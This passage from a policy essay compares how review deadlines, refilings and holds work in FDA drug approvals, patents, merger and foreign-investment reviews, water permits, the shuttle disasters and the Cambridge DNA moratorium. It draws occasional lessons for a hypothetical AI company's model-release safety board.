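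By March 2026 the FDA had approved four products as fast as promised, all within two months, and refused one, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. But those four were probably easier than average to review. One was a version of an antibiotic first approved in 2002, another was a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, and a third combined two existing cancer drugs. In January the FDA delayed two reviews, partly over safety concerns, according to The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, an Associated Press investigation. By November the FDA had approved about 12 of the 22 products with vouchers. The programme saved eight months or more for several of them, according to Wingrove and Abutaleb's Reuters report, *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*.

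It is too early to say whether these approvals were less safe, and there may never be enough of them to tell. If the 2008 study's rates applied, about two of 12 rushed drugs would have severe problems, compared with less than one of 12 others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance and might take years to appear.

The Independent reports that managers told some FDA staff reviewing an obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said there was no scientific precedent for a one-to-two-month review and that the FDA could not examine an application in the usual detail in that time. Companies also had reason to think that vouchers depended on politics, because the consumer group CSPI (2026) found that 10 of the 22 products belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White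 House.

#### The company that wanted to slow down

The diabetes drug Tzield shows that a company may not want a fast decision if the wrong person is going to make it. Its maker, Sanofi, received a voucher in October 2025 without applying for one and expected a decision on a new use of the drug by 21 April 2026. In January the FDA postponed the decision after safety reports that included two seizures and a death. (Sanofi says there is no established causal link between Tzield and the death.)

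FDA staff reportedly favoured approving Tzield, but Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the drug centre, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Sanofi then asked to withdraw the drug from the CNPV programme, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*. The company may have hoped that an ordinary review would leave the decision to the staff.

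Høeg lost her job in May. In June the FDA approved the new use for patients aged 8 to 17, on condition that a further trial confirms the benefit (BioSpace, *Sanofi wins type 1 diabetes nod for Tzield*). Sanofi had outlasted Høeg, but the approval left out adults, whom the staff had reportedly been willing to include. The public record doesn't show whether her objections narrowed the approval or the staff changed their own minds.

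The voucher programme may not last much longer than the people who ran it. Makary left in May, and the FDA has issued no new vouchers since. Reuters' sources say the council no longer meets and new applications are not advancing, though the health department says the pilot is continuing. The nine products still waiting may return to ordinary review times, according to *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* in Psychiatric Times. Congress never wrote the vouchers into law, so the FDA's new leaders could end the programme by not issuing any more.

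### A drug that came back three times

A company can resubmit a drug after a refusal, and it can win approval even when reviewers find that the main problems remain. The FDA refused the melanoma treatment Tudriqev in July 2025 and again in April 2026. In August its review team found that the maker, Replimune, still had not fixed the main deficiencies and agreed to refuse it a third time. But a director at the FDA's biologics centre overruled the team and approved the drug, according to BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again*.

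In the formal models' resubmission calculation, a reviewer with a good memory becomes harder to get past with each attempt. Replimune's reviewers had good memories, but they didn't make the final decision. An advisory committee had backed the drug by 10 votes to 3 in July, and the director gave its view a lot of weight. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, reports that the FDA usually follows its committees and tends to be more cautious than they are when it disagrees.

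Persistence was therefore only part of the reason Replimune won. The committee's vote was new, and the director required the company to confirm the benefit in a trial that should report in 2030. But the company had to resubmit to put the question to the committee and a different director, which it could not have done under a rule against resubmission.

### Patent refusals that are never final

A drug company may have to run another trial before it can resubmit, whereas a patent applicant may need only a fee and some redrafting. An examiner who thinks an invention is too obvious or not new rejects the applicant's claims, which define what the patent would cover. The applicant can amend the claims or argue against the rejection. If the examiner is still unpersuaded, the second rejection is usually labelled "final".

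The applicant then has two cheap ways to keep seeking a patent. A request for continued examination reopens the same application for another round of examination. A continuation is a new application that relies on the original description and keeps the original filing date, but may make different claims. The applicant can use either one repeatedly.

Lemley and Moore (2004) point out in *Ending Abuse of Patent Continuations* that the patent office can hardly ever refuse an application for good, because the applicant can refile it as a continuation. The examiner may eventually give in to an applicant who keeps refiling. An applicant can also accept a narrow patent now and use a continuation to pursue a broader one, or wait to see what competitors make and then write claims that cover it. Applicants can also have legitimate reasons to refile, since examiners make mistakes and inventors don't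 always describe their inventions well the first time.

The patent office can end repeat filings, but its ways of doing so are slow or rarely available. If the applicant appeals and loses, the decision can be final, but the applicant chooses whether to appeal. In the 2002 case *In re Bogese*, a federal appeals court let the office refuse an inventor who had filed 12 continuations in eight years without doing anything substantial to advance his application, but few applicants delay so blatantly.

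Congress did more to discourage waiting when it changed how long patents last. A patent used to run for 17 years from the date it was granted, so an applicant could prolong the review without shortening the patent, and might gain by surprising an industry with it years later. For applications filed since June 1995, a patent generally runs for 20 years from the earliest filing date. Each extra round of review now uses up some of the patent's life, which matters a lot for a drug and much less for software that will soon be obsolete.

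### Why a busy office grants more

Refiling may also affect how the patent office decides first applications. If it refuses one, the applicant may refile within months and add to the queue, whereas a grant usually ends the office's work on the application. Frakes and Wasserman (2015), in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, argue that a short-staffed office therefore has a reason to grant patents it ought to refuse.

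Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the patent office grants patents to avoid repeat work by comparing fields where applicants often refile with fields where they seldom do. If it does, its grant rate should rise more in the fields with frequent refiling when its backlog grows, and they found that it did. A high grant rate alone wouldn't prove this, because nobody knows how many applications deserve a patent. Comparing fields cancels out anything that affected them all equally, such as a more generous policy on patents. The comparison would still mislead if inventions in the fields with frequent refiling improved, or the law became more favorable to them, at the same time as the backlog grew.

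Individual examiners may not share the office's incentive. They have production quotas, and until 2010 they earned as much credit for a refiled application as for a new one. Refiled applications took less work because examiners already knew the file, so some may have welcomed them. The pressure to grant probably came as much from managers trying to reduce the backlog as from examiners worn down by persistent applicants.

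#### What less time does

Frakes and Wasserman's strongest evidence concerns the time examiners get for each application. The patent office gives examiners less time per application when they are promoted, so the most senior get roughly half the hours of the most junior. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman used records of individual applications to follow the same examiners through a series of promotions.

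After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. The extra patents seemed to be of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time as the most junior ones.

This is better evidence of cause than the drug studies provide. An FDA reviewer can spend longer on a difficult drug, so difficulty affects timing, but the patent office sets an examiner's hours by rank and type of technology, regardless of how doubtful an application looks. Comparing each examiner before and after promotion also removes fixed differences in strictness. However, besides reducing an examiner's time, promotion comes with more experience and less supervision, either of which could make the examiner more willing to grant patents. Frakes and Wasserman tried to separate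 these effects, but no study of promotions can do so completely. The office could settle the question by giving some randomly chosen examiners more hours.

Patent examiners also work to internal deadlines. In *Procrastination in the Workplace* (2016), Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners finished nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before the deadline. The FDA's approvals follow a similar pattern, which suggests that last-minute decisions are due more to deadlines than to anything particular to drugs.

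### Caps and fees on repeat filing

The patent office tried to limit repeat filing in 2007. Its new rules would have let an applicant file two continuations and one request for continued examination without justification. To file more, the applicant would have had to explain why the new material could not have been submitted earlier. The inventor Triantafyllos Tafas and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sued, and a judge in Virginia blocked the rules on 31 October, the day before they were due to take effect.

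The judge ruled in 2008 that the office had no authority to make the rules. In 2009 an appeals panel viewed most of the package more favourably but held that the limit on continuations conflicted with the patent statute. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, but a new director withdrew the rules that October before the court could decide. The office had tried to stop applicants from outlasting it, and they defeated the attempt because their right to refile came from Congress. An office that wants to cap repeat filings therefore needs the cap written into the law that creates the right to file.

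In January 2025 the office turned to something that it clearly does have the power to set, its fees.

| Filing | Fee for a large company |
|---|---|
| First request for continued examination | $1,500 |
| Each later request | $2,860 |
| Continuation more than six years after the earliest filing date it claims | $2,700 surcharge |
| Continuation more than nine years after that date | $4,000 surcharge |

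The fees for repeat patent filings are far too low to discourage a company that expects a patent to earn millions. They may discourage people from refiling for patents of little value, and small firms pay reduced rates. The fees could do more good by changing the patent office's incentives. If the fee covers the cost of reviewing a repeat filing, the office has less reason to grant a doubtful patent just to be rid of the applicant. A large fee increase might have this effect even if just as many applicants returned.

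### From thousands of cases to a few

The 313 drugs in the 2008 study were too few to settle the argument about deadlines, and an AI company's safety board that reviewed five models a year would need more than 60 years to review that many. The board will therefore never have enough cases to show statistically whether its hurried decisions are worse. It could instead have a second team repeat some reviews without a deadline and compare the results. This would be impractical for thousands of patents but manageable for five models.

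The patent office's reason for granting doubtful applications applies less to a safety board, which has no queue to shorten and so gains little by getting rid of a difficult case. Its members will also probably remember a model they held three months ago. But the board is vulnerable in a different way, because it deals with one company repeatedly and may owe its budget and its members' jobs to that company. No single firm can easily punish the FDA for a refusal, because the FDA depends on fees from a whole industry.

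The FDA's experience is most relevant to a board that must approve each model before release and is under pressure to decide quickly. If a board's holds expire on their own, an unsafe model can be released even if the board never rushes an approval.

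## Mergers, foreign investment and water permits: restarting the clock

When a project is approved by default at the end of a review period, applicants often give a reviewer that hasn't finished more time. Merging companies, foreign investors and dam owners all withdraw their applications and file them again, which starts a new review period for the same project. They usually do this because they expect a worse decision if they insist on the deadline.

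### American mergers: a hold that needs a judge

Before 1976, the US government often had to undo mergers after the companies had combined. It sued in 1957 over El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of another pipeline company, but El Paso kept the business until 1974. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore made companies report large deals in advance and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them.

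Either the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department takes the case. On its own authority, the agency can only delay the merger until the waiting period ends. To stop it after that, the agency has to ask a federal court for an injunction, and the companies may merge unless the court grants one. The FTC can also try a merger before its own administrative judge, but that takes so long that it still needs a court to stop the deal in the meantime.

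An agency that wants more than 30 days can issue a "second request" for documents and data, and the response can run to millions of pages. The agencies issue second requests in roughly 2 to 3 percent of reported deals. The companies then can't close the deal until 30 days after both have substantially complied. Complying usually takes months, so the length of the hold depends partly on how many lawyers the companies hire. The agency can lengthen the hold by asking for more or by disputing that the answers are complete.

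A buyer that fears a second request can withdraw its filing once and refile within two business days without paying a new fee. This gives the agency another 30 days. If a second request would add ten months, refiling is worth the extra month when it has a better than one-in-ten chance of preventing the request.

Companies that receive a second request usually sign a timing agreement, in which they promise not to close the deal for perhaps 60 to 90 days after complying, instead of the 30 that the law requires. In return, the agency's staff will listen to their arguments and negotiate remedies. The companies give up less than it seems by signing, because if they refuse, the staff will probably spend the 30 days preparing a lawsuit, and a judge may well block the deal until the court has ruled.

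Merger contracts also have deadlines, after which either side can withdraw. In July 2023, one week before the merger contract's deadline, a judge refused the FTC's request to halt Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. The companies extended the contract and closed the deal in October, once the British regulator had approved a revised version. A seller with a better offer might have refused the extension, and in that case the FTC would have stopped the merger despite losing in court.

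The FTC can still challenge a merger after the waiting period ends. In 2021 it began sending some companies letters warning that its investigation was still open and that they would complete their mergers at their own risk. In 2020 it had sued Facebook over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had let through in 2012 and 2014, but a judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025. A threat to sue later is much weaker than the power to delay a merger, because by then the agency has to break up a working business.

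### European mergers: silence clears the deal

The European Commission has more power than the American agencies, since it can prohibit a merger itself, but it faces stricter deadlines. It has 25 working days for an initial review, or 35 if the companies offer remedies. If it has serious doubts after that, it can open an in-depth investigation of 90 working days, which extensions can bring to 125. If the Commission misses the deadline at either stage, the law treats the merger as approved.

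The Commission can stop the clock when companies fail to provide information that it has formally demanded. It can accuse a company of holding back awkward documents in the hope that the deadline will protect it, and a company can accuse officials who have fallen behind of requesting unnecessary corrections to gain time. Omya, a Swiss minerals company, accused the Commission of this in court and lost in 2009.

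Officials can also gain time before the clock starts, because it starts only when the companies file a complete notification. In practice, companies show the Commission drafts for months beforehand. Microsoft announced the Activision deal in January 2022 but did not formally notify the Commission until the end of September, and those eight months fall outside the statutory deadlines.

The American gene-sequencing company Illumina completed its purchase of Grail, a maker of cancer tests, in August 2021 without waiting for the European Commission to finish its investigation. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million in 2023. In September 2024 the EU's highest court held that the Commission had never had jurisdiction. The ruling spared Illumina the fine, but the company had already spun Grail off in June under pressure from both European and American regulators.

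### Foreign investment: why companies restart the clock against themselves

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that the Treasury chairs, checks whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. It has 45 days for a review and can take another 45 for an investigation, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It can impose conditions on a deal, but only the President can prohibit one, and he has 15 days to decide. These time limits add up to at most 120 days.

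Many companies go through part of the sequence twice. According to CFIUS's annual report, companies filed 207 notices of deals in 2025, and the committee investigated 114 of them. Companies withdrew 61 of the notices and refiled 51. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, puts the share withdrawn and refiled at 25 percent, up from 20 percent in 2024 and 18 percent in 2023.

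The share of deals affected could be higher, because the total counts a refiled deal twice. Companies refiled 37 of the 207 notices within 2025, so the total covered about 170 deals. If no company refiled the same deal more than once, companies restarted the clock on about 30 percent of deals.

A company has several reasons to restart the clock on its own review. The most important is that the committee's silence wouldn't protect the deal. Once CFIUS has finished with a deal, neither it nor the President will normally reopen the case, unless the companies lied or broke an agreement. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that the committee's power to call in a deal never expires, so without this "safe harbor" the government can order the buyer to sell the business years later. Few banks would be happy to lend against a business under that threat.

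A company that doesn't withdraw may also be refused. If CFIUS has concerns that conditions won't resolve, it can refer the deal to the President, who must announce the decision publicly. CFIUS otherwise keeps even the existence of a filing confidential, so a company that withdraws can keep negotiating, or give up, with less publicity. Suppose a deal is worth $100 million to the buyer and has a 50 percent chance of approval today. If refiling costs $10 million but raises the chance to 80 percent, the buyer's expected gain rises from $50 million to $70 million.

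In September 2024 CFIUS let the Japanese company Nippon Steel refile its $15 billion bid for U.S. Steel, which restarted the clock and moved the decision past that November's presidential election. The committee couldn't agree and referred the deal to President Biden, who blocked it in January 2025. Nippon Steel sued and kept the contract in force past the end of Biden's term, and in April President Trump ordered a new review. He allowed the purchase in June, but Nippon Steel first had to promise large investments and give the government a "golden share" with a veto over some company decisions.

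#### Whether more time would help

In August 2018, Congress extended the first stage of review from 30 days to 45, which may have reduced withdrawals but didn't end them. By CFIUS's counts, companies withdrew 28 percent of notices during investigation in 2018 and 13 percent in 2019, but the share was back to 26 percent in 2021 and reached 30 percent in 2022. The mix of deals also changed in those years. Chinese purchases fell sharply, and from 2020 companies could use a short declaration for many simple deals, which probably left more of the difficult ones among the notices.

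CFIUS also tends to use all the time it is allowed. Deals that it cleared in the first stage in 2025 took 45.4 days on average, so almost none can have finished early. The average is slightly over the limit because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day. Half of the deals that closed in investigation took 91 days or more. These figures exclude days when government shutdowns stopped the clock, which added up to more than 120 days in 2025 and early 2026. A buyer could therefore wait much longer than the law appears to allow, even if no one asked for an extension.

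### Water permits: a year to act

Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a US state can block a federally licensed project that would pollute its waters. A dam owner, for example, needs a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and FERC can't grant it until the state has certified that the dam will meet water-quality standards. The state may certify, certify with conditions that become part of the licence, or refuse. If the state doesn't act within a reasonable time, at most one year, FERC can grant the licence without its certification.

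A state therefore has a veto if it acts on time, but otherwise it can only cause a delay of up to a year. For decades states avoided the deadline by having applicants withdraw and refile their requests before the year was up. FERC accepted this even when nothing in the application had changed. In 2018 its position was that a resubmission restarted the clock "no matter how formulaic or perfunctory" the process was, according to Cozen O'Connor's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Strict One-Year Deadline on State Waivers*.

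#### Hoopa Valley and the Klamath dams

The power company PacifiCorp owned ageing dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Their licence expired in 2006, but the law let PacifiCorp keep running them on annual licences while its application for a new one was pending. The dams didn't meet modern environmental standards, and upgrading them was presumably not worth the money. PacifiCorp wanted to decommission the lower ones.

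In 2010 PacifiCorp, the two states, several tribes, farmers and conservation groups signed a settlement that aimed to decommission the dams by 2020. It put the states' water reviews on hold and required PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its requests as often as necessary to keep the one-year deadline from passing. PacifiCorp did this with a one-page letter withdrawing the request and resubmitting it unchanged. The federal money the settlement depended on never came, and the dams kept operating.

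The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the settlement. In 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had lost their authority to rule on PacifiCorp's requests. FERC refused because it considered each letter a new request with its own one-year review period. The tribe went to court, and in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in its favor. By then, the requests had been pending for more than a decade.

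The judges held that PacifiCorp's letters were "not new requests at all", and that the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" was a failure to act. The states' supporters worried that a strict limit would force states to decide on incomplete applications, but PacifiCorp's had been complete for years. The problem went well beyond the Klamath. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than ten years.

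FERC argued that a ruling for the tribe would be pointless, because the agency would then have to deny the licence, PacifiCorp would have to file a plan to decommission the dams, and that plan would need its own water certificates. The judges replied that the ruling would at least bring the tribe and FERC back into the negotiations. FERC approved the removal of four dams in 2022, and crews finished the work in 2024. The removal took place under a revised settlement, so it's hard to say whether the ruling sped it up.

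The Klamath case shows why a review shouldn't always get more time just because the reviewer and the proposer agree to it. PacifiCorp could keep running its dams under the old terms, and the states kept their power over the new terms. Much of the harm from the delay fell on the tribe, but the other parties could renew the delay without the tribe's agreement.

#### When the applicant asks for more time

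The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in December 2019, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Applicants who disliked a state's conditions, and who had ever withdrawn and refiled, could then claim that the state had lost its authority and that the conditions were void.

The village of Morrisville, Vermont, applied to the state in January 2014 for certification of its hydroelectric dams, then withdrew and refiled that November and again in September 2015 while it tried to talk officials out of strict conditions on water flows. Vermont reluctantly agreed to the second delay but insisted on a firm timetable and on its recommended flows, and refused any extension beyond December. It issued a certificate with conditions in 2016. Morrisville challenged the conditions in the state's courts, lost in 2019, and only then argued that Vermont's one-year deadline had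 passed before it issued the certificate.

In *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit rejected as "gamesmanship" an applicant's claim that the state had lost its power of review by letting the applicant withdraw its request. A state keeps that power if the applicant withdraws on its own initiative and for its own benefit. Otherwise, an applicant could ask for more time and later claim that the state had lost its power by agreeing.

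The question is now who wanted the delay and why, which is harder to answer than whether a year has passed. The D.C. Circuit cites a case in which California had explicitly asked an applicant to refile over a five-year period, and FERC found that the state had waived its authority. New York also lost its authority after asking an applicant to agree to a later official date of receipt. Neither *Hoopa Valley* nor *Morrisville* settles how much an applicant must change a request before it counts as new, so an applicant that makes real improvements every eleven months could perhaps restart the clock indefinitely.

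#### The rule in December 2026

The current federal rule, which is more favorable to the states, has been in force since 27 November 2023, according to EPA's *CWA Section 401 Regulatory Requirements*. On 2 December 2026 the agency announced a final rule to replace it, after proposing one in January. The new rule will bar states and tribes from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit, according to EPA (2026). It also sets one list of the information needed to start a review, limits the review to water quality, and lets a state change a certificate only if the applicant agrees.

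The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026), so the 2023 version still applied in early December. The new rule may not last, because EPA restricted the states' power in 2020 under Trump, loosened the restrictions in 2023 under Biden and has now tightened them again.

Congress may have made some of the changes more durable. On 3 December Trump signed a law on permits that CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* calls the biggest overhaul of the process in decades. UA.News' *EPA limits states’ authority to block pipelines*, relaying a report in The Hill from before the signing, reports that the bill would put similar limits on section 401 and bar states from refusing a project that could be changed to meet the standard.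 A future EPA can't repeal a statute, so these limits would bind the states for longer than the rule if the signed law kept them.

### What reviewers do as a deadline approaches

When a reviewer doesn't yet know enough to decide on a project, it can wait if its silence blocks the project, but it has to act before the deadline if its silence counts as approval.

A state that lacks the data it needs can deny a certificate "without prejudice", which lets the applicant try again once it has done the studies. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit accepted that such a denial counts as acting in time. The applicant may find this much like withdrawing and refiling, except that it now has a refusal on its record. Banning states from asking for withdrawals could therefore produce more denials instead of faster approvals, unless the new law prevents such denials too.

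A review body can also ask for more information, which is often reasonable and hard for an outsider to challenge. A second request suspends an American merger whether or not the agency needs all the documents. EPA's single list of required information should make it harder for states to delay the start of the one-year review period by calling an application incomplete, but it may also mean they spend part of that year waiting for a study that the list left out.

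A reviewer can also bargain for time, as the American agencies do with timing agreements and EPA did with makers of new chemicals. This works only if the reviewer can do something the other side would like less than a longer wait. CFIUS can refer a deal to the President, and Vermont could have imposed its conditions straight away. The invented AI safety board has no such threat, because it can't refuse a release or sue to stop it. If it asked for an extra month after its last renewal, management would have little reason to agree unless the directors were likely to side with the safety board.

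| Review | Time limit | If nobody decides | How the reviewer gets more time | Who can forbid the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers | 30 days | The companies may merge | Second request, refiling, timing agreement | Usually a court |
| EU mergers | 25 working days, then 90 | The merger counts as approved | Demand for missing information, agreed extension | The Commission |
| Foreign investment in the US | 45 days, then 45 | The deal gets no safe harbor | Withdrawal and refiling | The President |
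| US water certificates | One year at most | The state loses its say | Denial without prejudice, withdrawal by the applicant | The state |

Meeting a deadline may leave other people worse off. In their 2008 study of deadlines in administrative law, Gersen and O'Connell point out that an agency in a hurry may skip procedures that would have improved its decision, such as a round of public comment. It may also take staff off work that has no deadline. An agency that meets every merger deadline may thus be neglecting its price-fixing investigations, which wouldn't show up in the merger figures alone.

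A state that misses the section 401 deadline by even a day loses its power over the project, whereas an agency that is late with a regulation can usually still issue it. The state therefore has a much stronger reason to refuse or to seek an extension. A legislature that wants prompt decisions has to consider how a reviewer can avoid the deadline as well as how long the deadline is.

### Pressure off the record

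Statutes set out a reviewer's formal powers, but much of the bargaining happens in conversation. An official can prompt a withdrawal without asking for one, by phoning to mention that an application "isn't looking good". In Morrisville's case, internal correspondence discussed a suggestion from state officials that the village withdraw and refile. The judges decided that even if the advice had prompted the first withdrawal, there was no evidence that Vermont wanted the delay for itself. They could consider the question only because someone had written the suggestion down. EPA's ban on requesting withdrawals will be hard to enforce because spoken requests may leave no record, particularly if the applicant would prefer a delay to a refusal.

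Court records also over-represent applicants who have little left to lose. Morrisville made its argument about time only after it had failed to overturn the conditions. A utility with a dozen dams in one state, or an investor that expects to bring CFIUS another deal next year, has good reason to accept a delay quietly. Companies may also drop a purchase after their lawyers warn them about the likely review, which leaves no filing to count.

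The published figures don't show all of the pressure either. Of the 61 notices that companies withdrew from CFIUS in 2025, ten ended in abandoned deals. The CFIUS report groups deals that failed for commercial reasons with those where the committee found no acceptable remedy or the companies rejected its terms. Even separate totals might not help much, since a deal can fail commercially because the review took so long. Presidents issued only nine decisions in the ten years to 2025, while companies filed 2,263 notices, so a count of formal prohibitions would miss most of the committee's influence. The lawyers who negotiate these cases would probably reveal more in interviews, although they have clients to protect and may need the committee's goodwill in later cases.

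## Safety objections and research pauses before AI

Accident investigators question the people who were present, so their inquiries often show what people said to each other during a hold, which merger filings and permit records seldom do. Two space shuttle disasters, one city's dispute over gene splicing and several pauses in research on dangerous viruses are unusually well documented. The accounts show who had to prove what, how people used the delay, and who ended it.

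### Challenger: advice reversed in an evening

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger at 9:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints too stiff to seal in time.

On a conference call that began at 8:45 the evening before the launch, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, advised against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. That was the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, and hot gas had blown past some of the seals on that one. NASA's booster managers disputed the advice. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled", according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. But he said he wouldn't recommend a launch over Thiokol's objections,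 so the engineers could probably have blocked it as long as their company backed them.

At about 10:30 Thiokol's team asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, the two engineers who argued hardest against launching, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs of soot. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. By about 11 they had rejoined the call and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

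#### Who had to prove what

Thiokol normally had to satisfy NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have proved that. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how the seals behaved in the cold, but he had no figures to give NASA's managers when they asked him to quantify his concerns. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that even the launch would not have proved that the joints always failed in the cold, because five of them held.

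When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission that the managers had recommended launching because they found the temperature data "inconclusive". Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

NASA's managers had fair reasons to doubt that cold was the main problem. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and O-rings had sealed at 30°F in a laboratory rig. Officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. But these were much weaker reasons to think the launch was safe.

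Concern about the schedule made the objection seem more disruptive than it was. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that with a 53-degree limit the shuttle might not fly until April. He was considering a permanent rule for every launch, but the engineers were trying to stop one launch on an exceptionally cold morning, and a warmer day in Florida was probably not far off. A reviewer can make the two harder to confuse by stating that a hold covers only one case and what will end it. It's less clear how much the pressure from NASA affected the decision. Boisjoly felt it strongly, while Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

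#### An objection that stayed low down

The people who could have postponed the launch never heard about the dispute. After an earlier call, at 5:45, one NASA manager thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. Another, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions, and he decided not to tell his superiors. At 11:30 Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The commission thought it highly unlikely that top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

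A formal hold had already failed in a similar way. After a flight in 1985 damaged a seal, Mulloy placed a constraint on later launches, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger. Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy was in effect both reviewer and decider, so he could lift the hold whenever he wanted.

### Columbia and the independent engineers

A piece of foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers asked for military images of the wing, but managers dropped the requests. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had once again expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

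That August the board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, a booster manager could not have waived his own constraint.

NASA set up an authority of this kind under its chief engineer by early 2005, and gave named engineers formal power over particular systems. Michael Griffin, who took over NASA that April, soon replaced it with a looser arrangement that delegated this power through the engineering directors of NASA's field centres. The directors were independent of the shuttle's managers, but their funding came through the centres, although the board had wanted it to come directly from headquarters. NASA kept a separate process that let engineers take objections as far as the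 head of the agency.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, and they didn't press the matter further because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and came back safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike Aldrich in 1986, he had heard the objection, and the decision to launch was clearly his.

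#### Why disasters are a biased sample

Challenger is famous because the engineers were right and seven people died. The flights after Mulloy's earlier waivers returned safely, and without the disaster few people would have heard of those waivers. Hardy testified that the argument on the eve of the launch resembled many earlier ones about readiness. If so, managers had probably overridden other objections without harm, and engineers had probably won some arguments too, though a launch that is rightly postponed doesn't lead to a presidential commission.

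Case reports are good evidence of how an objection can fail, for instance because managers reverse the burden of proof or don't pass the warning on. Estimating how often objections fail, or how often the objectors are right, would require a list of every objection, including those that engineers withdrew and those that managers accepted.

### Cambridge: three months, then three more

Scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to persuade their neighbours that gene splicing was safe enough to continue. Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins genes from different organisms, and some biologists feared that an altered microbe could escape and cause disease. In June 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned from a newspaper that Harvard planned a special laboratory for the work, and he called a public hearing for 23 June.

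Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*, but the city council approved only three months, by 5 votes to 4, at a second hearing on 7 July. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes it as a "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest levels under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Less risky experiments could continue.

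The council also asked for a review board. Many people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research and some neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this in a letter to the council because he thought it would set members against each other (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead chose nine residents, including a nurse, a doctor and a structural engineer. They spent roughly 100 hours on testimony and discussion, and at one session had scientists from both sides argue before them as if to a jury.

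Three months wasn't enough, so the council extended the moratorium for another three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The board reported on 21 December and recommended allowing the P3 experiments under the federal guidelines, with extra local safeguards. The text from the Cambridge City Council shows that the ordinance that followed in February 1977 required laboratories to write a safety manual and train all their staff, and created a city biohazards committee to review the manuals. P4 experiments remained banned.

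The vote was unanimous. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for the ordinance. The council had adopted all eight of the board's proposed amendments. Council members had been split almost evenly seven months earlier, so the board may have changed some minds or given doubters a respectable reason to agree. Vellucci may simply have seen that he had lost.

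The moratorium's three-month limit put pressure on both sides. Research could resume when it expired, so opponents who wanted restrictions had to get them written and passed before then. Harvard and MIT couldn't safely stay silent, because the council had already found a majority for a pause and might find one for stricter limits.

Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. Clear rules may well have reassured companies, but the companies also had Harvard and MIT next door, and one city isn't enough evidence to tell which mattered more.

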